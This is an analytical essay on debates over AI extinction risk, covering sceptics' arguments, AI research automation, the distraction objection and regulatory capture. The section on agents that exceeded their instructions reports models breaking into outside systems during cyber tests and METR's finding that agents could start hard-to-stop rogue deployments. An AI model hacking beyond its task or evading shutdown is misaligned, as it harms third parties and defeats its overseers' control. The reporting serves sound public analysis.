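Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, tried to show this in two essays in September 2026. In the first, he describes the kind of system he thinks Hubinger has in mind. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, only produces text. To make an agent, a programmer writes an ordinary program that sends the LLM a goal and a description of the current situation, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step, records the result and repeats the process.

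Millions of software developers use such agents without trouble. Newport notes that OpenAI checked tens of millions of records of its coding agents and found no severe incidents. He thinks agents become dangerous when a company gives them hacking tools, removes the LLM's safeguards, puts few limits on what the program will carry out, and leaves it running unsupervised for days with instructions never to give up.

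This account weakens Li's point about intentions and Gowers's point about wants. The program keeps pursuing its goal and looking for ways around obstacles, though nothing in the loop needs to be conscious. If it breaks into a computer, the owner suffers the same harm whether or not this behavior counts as wanting.

Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, then argues that such agents will not become superintelligent. He gives three reasons:

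1. Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible.
2. Making LLMs larger won't be nearly enough, because many important technical innovations are still missing.
3. AI companies expect their models to make the missing discoveries themselves, through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. Newport calls this a "trope" that futurists have repeated since the 1960s without engaging with the technical details.

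The first reason is true but weaker than it seems. For thousands of years, farmers bred better wheat by keeping what worked, without knowing about genes. AI companies also work largely by trial and measurement, so they could produce an ability before anyone can explain it. Newport traces the idea in the third reason to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. The idea's age doesn't make it wrong. Newport's more useful point is that nobody had shown how the process would work.

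Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he still wants someone to intervene against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose pursuit of superintelligence he considers reckless even if it fails. He compares the experiment behind the Hugging Face attack to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one reaches its destination before it crashes. He says slowing these two companies would not stop AI progress in general, because systems that study proteins or drive cars have little to do with LLMs.

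He adds that companies could stop developing the dangerous kind of agent with almost no effect on their projected revenue. This seems optimistic, since the ability to work for days without supervision makes an agent both useful to customers and risky.

### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Yann LeCun, who puts AI doom far below nuclear holocaust, thinks LLMs lack the "world model" that an intelligent system needs. LLMs learn to predict text, while a world model predicts what will happen after an action. A robot with a good world model could work out that pushing a glass off a table will break it, and choose another action without having to break any glasses first. Brown University (2026) quotes LeCun as calling the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

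LeCun grants that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code. But according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he says they are "completely useless" for signals such as video from industrial sensors. He says this is why we lack household robots and cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

LeCun's argument matters for extinction because an AI that killed everyone would have to run power stations and repair its own computers. A system that can't handle the physical world would still depend on the people it killed. But this limit may not last. LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion and, according to Smith (2025), aims to build AI that understands physics, keeps a lasting memory and plans. If LeCun is right about LLMs and AMI Labs succeeds, AI will gain the missing abilities through a different technology. He also has a commercial interest in the claim that his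 competitors have chosen the wrong one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, said in 2023 that he was not that concerned about extinction, "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). In an interview with Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*, he argued that LLMs have reached a "point of diminishing returns". In February 2025 he wrote in Fortune that pure scaling (making models larger and training them on more data) had failed to produce artificial general intelligence.

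Even if Marcus is right about scaling, he could still be wrong about how far the technology will go. In World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, he discusses how developers are quietly abandoning the idea that scale is enough and what they do to compensate. If they now combine LLMs with other methods, we can no longer predict what their systems will be able to do from the limits of scale alone. Newport's second reason has the same weakness.

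### Programming and mathematics

Some of the sceptics' descriptions are already out of date. In May 2025 Marcus said LLMs were useful for "auto-complete on steroids", by which he meant tasks such as coding and brainstorming, according to AFP's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). A year later METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that agents could recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code, work that would take a person weeks.

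The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are even harder to describe as auto-complete. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems.

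The same month, an internal Claude model found the core of a method that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that the model did this without human input.

These results overturn the claim that such abilities were far off, and the claim that LLMs can only rearrange what people have already written. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's model could also fail often without serious consequences. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. An AI trying to take over the world would have no equivalent way to check which plans work, and a failed attempt would alert people. The results also don't address LeCun's claim about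 video and sensors, since none of this work involved the physical world.

### AI's part in AI research

The evidence on self-improvement has also changed. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin included the 26% figure in his criticisms of the company, and that Dario Amodei treated it as ordinary business.

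Newport's complaint that self-improvement has no mechanism is therefore much weaker than it was. AI now does a substantial part of the work that produces better AI. However, that doesn't mean progress will run away. If the 26% were a share of all working time and needed no supervision, handing it to Claude would make research about 35% faster, not many times faster. (Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true effect could be larger.)

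Thomas Kwa of METR makes a similar point about code. If researchers spend half their time programming and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% of the original time, because the other half takes as long as before. Even instant programming could only double the speed. Kwa says some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

AI progress would run away only if each generation of AI sped up research by more than the next improvement got harder to find. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of generations will fit into two years. But if the problems get harder at the same rate as the research speeds up, every generation takes a year and progress doesn't accelerate. We can't tell from Good's argument which of these will happen.

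Outsiders have little data to help them find out. Anthropic showed METR extensive internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

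METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Tests have also found direct evidence of limits. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 that June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On an open-ended research problem, though, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's tasks were too easy to show how much it could do.

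### Agents that exceeded their instructions

AI agents can also now cause harm outside a test. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

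Claude models had also broken into outside systems in four earlier incidents, but these are weaker evidence that AI disregards instructions. A testing company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", Mowshowitz reports, but the company later retreated from the letter.

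Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Such incidents are evidently rare, but one of the four happened in January 2026 and nobody at Anthropic noticed it until August.

Most of these cases fit Newport's description of a dangerous agent, one given hacking tools and few safeguards. They support his view that much of the danger comes from how an agent is set up. They don't show a model trying to escape human control permanently, and none came close to killing people.

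METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR thought they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down in the following months. The companies could withdraw from the study without explanation and remove confidential information, so the published findings may leave out unflattering details.

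Some people who reject the extinction scenario still accept that an AI agent might eventually escape. The programmer Armin Ronacher thinks humanity would have little reason to fear extinction even if nobody slowed down. But in *P(doom)*, Ronacher (2026) considers it "entirely in the realm of possibility" that an agent could hack into other computers and copy itself there to survive, though he doesn't think this is close.

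### Low risk because of limited abilities

METR's October 2026 review is the most relevant evidence on what the sceptics can claim. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from pursuing the wrong goals. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of the company's safeguards and training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

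This supports what Newport, LeCun and Marcus say about the present, since METR also thinks today's systems are too limited to cause a catastrophe. But this reassurance weakens as the models improve. A year earlier, METR (2025) had already listed limited capabilities among its reasons for considering Claude Opus 4 safe. Since then, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic has raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and its best research tests have become too easy to measure further progress. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that dangerous abilities could change suddenly with scale.

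The October review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto it but removed nothing. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company to be independent, because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a building with some of them. Such ties would more likely make METR too lenient than too harsh, so they are a reason to discount its agreement that the risk is low, but not its criticism of Anthropic's methods.

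The main disagreement is therefore about how long the limits will last. Newport doesn't claim to know that superintelligence is impossible, so there is still a probability to estimate. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that nobody will build a superintelligence this century, and thinks that one would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%, eight times the level at which the hypothetical $100 billion rule broke even. To bring the risk below that level, the sceptic would have to be almost 99.9% sure that nobody will build one. The record of 2026 makes that degree of confidence very hard to defend, though it doesn't show that anyone will build a superintelligence.

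## The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some critics object to extinction estimates mainly because they draw attention and money away from present harms. Legislatures, foundations and newspapers have limited time, money and space, so every hour or dollar spent on extinction, they argue, is taken from work on fraud, discrimination, the treatment of workers and surveillance. This argument is right only if interest in extinction reduces the number of laws, grants and news stories about present harms.

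### From the pause letter to Hubinger's post

The objection became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, rejected the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

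*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, urged regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have". Her remark raises a concern about fairness that a sum of expected deaths leaves out. Extinction would kill everyone, but today's harms fall mainly on certain groups, and the people who set the priorities seldom belong to them.

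In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They argued that talk of an all-powerful machine distracts from present harms by encouraging countries to race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They said it also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate (recounted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*).

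Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender gave the most detailed list of neglected harms that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their list includes wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. As an example of misdirection, they cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless and aimed at theoretical dangers. They also say that language models cannot reason. The mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 make that claim very hard to maintain, but the harms they list occur whether or not language models can reason.

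Several critics, including Shendruk, revived this objection in September 2026 after Hubinger's post. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, contrasts the warnings with the pollution, fake nude images and disinformation that people already suffer because of AI. She also counts the fear itself as a harm, after receiving many messages from anxious readers.

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, blames the press for the distraction. He says the real story is that America's "public interest regulators no longer function", and complains that coverage that month left out words such as "corruption" and "deregulation". But a regulator too weak to stop an insurer from using faulty software to deny care can't stop a rogue AI either, so people who fear extinction have as much reason as Bode to want regulators repaired.

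Bode also treats the warnings as predictions that software will become conscious, but software can cause harm without being conscious, as Newport's account of AI agents shows. He accepts that criminals could use such agents to develop biological weapons or take down a power grid. Many of the people he criticises want governments to prevent these uses.

### What the argument has to assume

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in premises and found most of them poorly supported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not a neutral verdict. In their version, the first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

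1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for regulating themselves.
3. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. Politicians aim their bills at future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

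Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both this growth and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they were already powerful, and the tobacco and energy industries used their influence to play down risks. Against the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to worry about dangerous AI would have little reason to silence its employees.

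Against the fourth, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because critics say legislators' time is scarce, and legislators had already spent months on the bill before Newsom vetoed it.

The most important assumption is in the second premise, that one cause can gain attention only if another loses it. Swoboda and colleagues answer that concern about extinction may also draw attention to AI's other risks. They concede some real trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and abusive text from training data would help reduce discrimination but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

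Some work may address both present harms and extinction risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. If AI-generated falsehoods leave people unable to agree on basic facts, for example, a government will find it harder to contain a deadly pandemic.

The philosopher Huw Price also thinks governments should deal with both kinds of risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to *Nature*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He takes his rough limit for extinction by AI from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He says *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be sure the risk was below such a limit.

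This is a good answer to anyone who wants people to stop talking about extinction, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget between extinction risk and present harms. A one-in-10-million chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, which would justify some research but would not put extinction ahead of everything else. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies about 30 million expected deaths, which might be enough to put extinction first.

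Whether talk of extinction is a distraction depends largely on how likely extinction is. Hanna and Bender can call it one because they consider the danger imaginary, but someone who puts the risk at 10% could say that Hanna and Bender are the ones distracting people. The objection is most persuasive to people in between. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might still think a legislature would do more good by spending its next hour on fraud, because lawmakers know much more about preventing fraud than about preventing extinction.

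### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose afterwards which ones to test.

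Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

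As expected, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted P-value in brackets indicates how easily chance alone could produce an effect that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First or second study | Third study |
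|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01), first study | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37), second study | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051), second study | +0.11 (0.67) |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would appear confirmed by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

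The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just misses that threshold. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, and the simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. They rated immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them.

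They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if one of them is the end of humanity. A scale that stops at 10 may be too short to show the difference.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post, goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The article's main analysis uses ratings, which let people rate every risk highly, even though a legislature can't pass every bill. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the main analysis doesn't use those rankings. Participants also read the extinction headlines in addition to their usual news, whereas an extinction story in a newspaper takes the place of another story. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of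 present ones.

### Grants, laws and summit agendas

Public concern only partly determines what a legislature does. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, and lobbyists, donors and party leaders influence their choices. Voters could be very worried about deepfakes while a committee spends its whole session on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that extinction talk doesn't distract individuals, but leaves open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

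The available funding data don't show a decline in support for work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction. Ford's annual support for DAIR therefore rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. Over the same period, its annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

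These figures rule out a collapse in funding, but the grants might have grown more if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT brought money and attention to almost everything connected with AI, and foundations often take months to decide on a grant. The figures also end in 2023, well before the much larger wave of warnings in 2026.

Google searches from 2022 and 2023 suggest the same. After adjusting for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction were associated with fewer about copyright, but had no clear relationship with searches for algorithmic bias. This evidence is weak, since other events could have influenced searches about both extinction and copyright. Counting news stories about regulators before and after Hubinger's post would test Bode's complaint more directly.

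Governments have also continued to act on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Biden's October 2023 executive order dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2025 two-thirds of American states were considering AI laws to fill gaps in federal protection, according to Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter to Congress from advocacy groups.

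The best evidence that extinction talk crowds out present harms is the agenda of the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk were about catastrophic dangers, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British government said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle those subjects. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of local problems such as air pollution. Their defence is reasonable if someone else does take up the other subjects. But less talk of extinction doesn't guarantee more attention to present harms, which also got muted treatment at the Paris summit of February 2025.

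People who worry about extinction may have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who wanted to get the public involved in AI policy, tested messages on 1,063 people. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, but that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health made people more concerned.

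### Joint campaigns over state laws

Supporters of the two causes have repeatedly worked together in the United States to stop federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws. This would be surprising if the causes were competing for the same attention. In May 2025 a House committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. DAIR signed a letter against it, NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), alongside Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which both campaign for safety rules on advanced AI. The signatories expected to disagree about other parts of the bill, but on this one they wrote, "we are united". The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

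That November, supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. DAIR and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, joined Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI in signing the letter that Demand Progress published. The letter lists discrimination, sexual deepfakes and rent-setting software alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The bill text released in December did not include pre-emption.

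The next attempt came closer to forcing a choice between the two causes. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information and report critical incidents, and would give their employees whistleblower protection. In return, states would lose, for three years, much of their power to regulate AI. They could still regulate how companies deploy a model but not how they develop it.

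Congress would thus be giving up state laws that protect people now in exchange for federal rules on catastrophic risk. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). This version of the distraction argument is stronger than the claim that extinction talk diverts attention, because Congress can sacrifice one cause for the other even if the public cares about both.

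Several supporters of rules for advanced AI also rejected the bargain. The Alliance for Secure AI signed a letter against it with AI Now and more than a hundred other groups. ARI warned in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the bargain could nullify a wide range of state protections. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thought that, as written, its pre-emption clause would make it do more harm than good.

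Check My Ads' joint letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, gives a technical reason for the alliance. Its signatories argue that only training can make a model safe, whether the danger is that it helps someone build a biological weapon or that it refuses loans because of race. A company could therefore claim that almost any rule about a model's behaviour regulates its development. Companies can also filter a model's output, so "only" is an exaggeration, but the signatories are right that laws against either danger would face the same legal challenge.

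In September 2026 some of these groups went beyond opposing pre-emption. Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which are better known for work on elections and consumer protection, signed a letter to the Senate with the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they warn of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They ask for binding safety standards and independent audits, and for states to be allowed to pass stricter laws. They add that additional rules to protect children from chatbots also deserve attention.

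These groups evidently didn't think that mentioning extinction would hurt their other causes. But they could ask for everything at once in a letter, so the letters don't show what they would give up if the Senate offered them only part of it. The fight over pre-emption was still going on in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC, which had signed both 2025 letters, had contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025.

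## The objection that the warnings serve the companies that give them

Many of the loudest warnings about extinction come from companies that sell AI, and critics suspect them of a commercial motive, though they disagree about what it is. Alexander, who set out to refute the suspicion, distinguishes three versions:

1. Fear sells the product or the company's shares, because an AI that is smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for office work.
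2. Fear of the future diverts attention from what the company is doing now.
3. Fear leads to rules that only a few large companies can meet.

These versions need different evidence. The first requires evidence that the warnings attract customers or investors, and the second requires evidence that a company escapes scrutiny because of them. The third depends on what the proposed rules say, and could be true even if everyone who gives a warning believes it.

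### Does fear sell shares?

The suspicion that the warnings help companies sell shares comes mainly from timing. Benthall noticed that the warnings of September 2026 came when AI companies were about to offer shares. Karpf adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing its offering while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

But fear of AI seems to have made Anthropic's public offering harder. After Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the AI industry of "gambling with our lives", Anthropic had to defend its safety record to the press, Koopman (2026) reported in *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. CNBC reported that the company's filing would list a backlash against AI among the risks to investors. A company that can talk about a $30 trillion market also has a more direct way to excite investors than warning about extinction.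 Nobody has measured the overall effect of the warnings, and a warning might impress a business customer but alarm a shareholder.

Karpf (2026) makes a better point in the newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was very concerned but not concerned enough to delay the share offering. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, Anthropic has since pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Such delays go beyond talk, but the evidence for them comes from Amodei.

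### Does fear hide present conduct?

Hoes and Gilardi found no lasting sign that headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms, but a company could still benefit if lawmakers wrote rules only for future disasters. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed letting the government block a model because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An agency with only those powers could not block a model for discriminating against tenants or helping fraudsters.

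In The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative columnist Erick Erickson points out that Amodei's September essay on slowing down AI also omits product liability, which would make companies pay for the damage their products do. Liability costs rise with the harm a company causes, while audits cost a large company about the same regardless of harm.

This gives the second version only limited support, because the June essay also discusses job losses at length and says AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause. A company trying to hide its present effects would hardly bring these up. Coxon's accusation was also about what the companies were already doing.

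### Baptists and bootleggers

The third version has the longest history. Andreessen (2023) described the AI debate as one of "Baptists and bootleggers," economists' name for the alliance behind bans on alcohol. Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competitors. In his analogy, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear an AI disaster, and the bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if the government licensed a few suppliers and kept out startups and open-source developers.

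Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the largest banks grew larger. He also argues that Baptists who receive a salary or grant for criticising AI are bootleggers too. He told a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the*.

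The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory doesn't require anyone to lie, so proof that the Baptists are sincere doesn't refute it. However, it explains who supports a law, not whether the law is good. For example, a law requiring smoke alarms benefits the companies that make them and also saves lives.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had just published an essay that called AI "a real and mysterious creature" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company mainly responsible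 for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

Anthropic and the Trump administration had already clashed over state AI laws. The company had called a proposed federal moratorium on them "too blunt" and then endorsed a major AI bill in California, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Clark called the accusation of regulatory capture "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The journalist Albergotti, drawing on years of judging corporate claims, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

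In March 2026 Sacks made the charge more specific, saying Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release a model or sell AI chips abroad. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he allowed that the company's motive might be ideological rather than a wish to shut out competitors. The charge is then about what the rules would do, so Anthropic can't answer it by proving that it means well. In August he compared the company's plans to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

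In September, when Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together, Sacks accused them of trying to form a cartel. He renewed the charge of regulatory capture at the end of November, after *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out a more detailed plan. As VandeHei and Allen summarise it, the plan asks Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and a government power to block training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sacks objected that these requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

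### The best case for the capture charge

Erickson makes the fullest version of this case. (He says that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote most of the column when he asked it to pull the threads together, which doesn't make the argument better or worse.)

He starts with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major carrier. Competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products would normally risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged this, writing that the government could help by mediating or enabling the talks. The auditors might not be independent. Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should get desks inside the companies, but Sacks and Gyges have both questioned METR's independence from Anthropic. The Patriot Post argues that the experts advising a new agency would come from nonprofits that depend on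 the same donors, some of whom have invested in Anthropic.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complicated certification process would require, while a startup would have to hire them. An agency with the power to approve models could therefore end up protecting the largest companies long after the people who proposed it had left, whatever they had intended.

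Some critics on the left accept much of this but see the risk of capture as a reason for tougher rules that the companies don't write. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls it foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring to bank supervision, since bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

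### What the rules would cost a small firm

The size of the fixed costs matters less than who has to pay them. Amodei's June proposal would require testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. If the audits and extra staff cost $20 million a year, they would take two-thirds of a startup's $30 million budget, but a startup of that size could not train a model anywhere near the threshold. The same rules would add 2% to the spending of a company that puts $1 billion into training.

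Most startups would never enter an approval process "keyed to model size", so The Patriot Post misidentifies the companies most at risk when it warns that Anthropic would get through and startups would not. The process would be hardest on challengers that have just raised enough money for their first very large model. They would face the full cost without Anthropic's revenue, and a long wait for approval could hurt them more than the auditor's fee.

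Sacks's point about small custom models depends on how the law counts computing power. Many businesses adapt a large open model with a little extra training. They would be exempt if the law counted only that extra training, but thousands of small firms could exceed the threshold if it also counted the computing power used to train the original model. The threshold could also cover more firms over time, because computing power gets cheaper and because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

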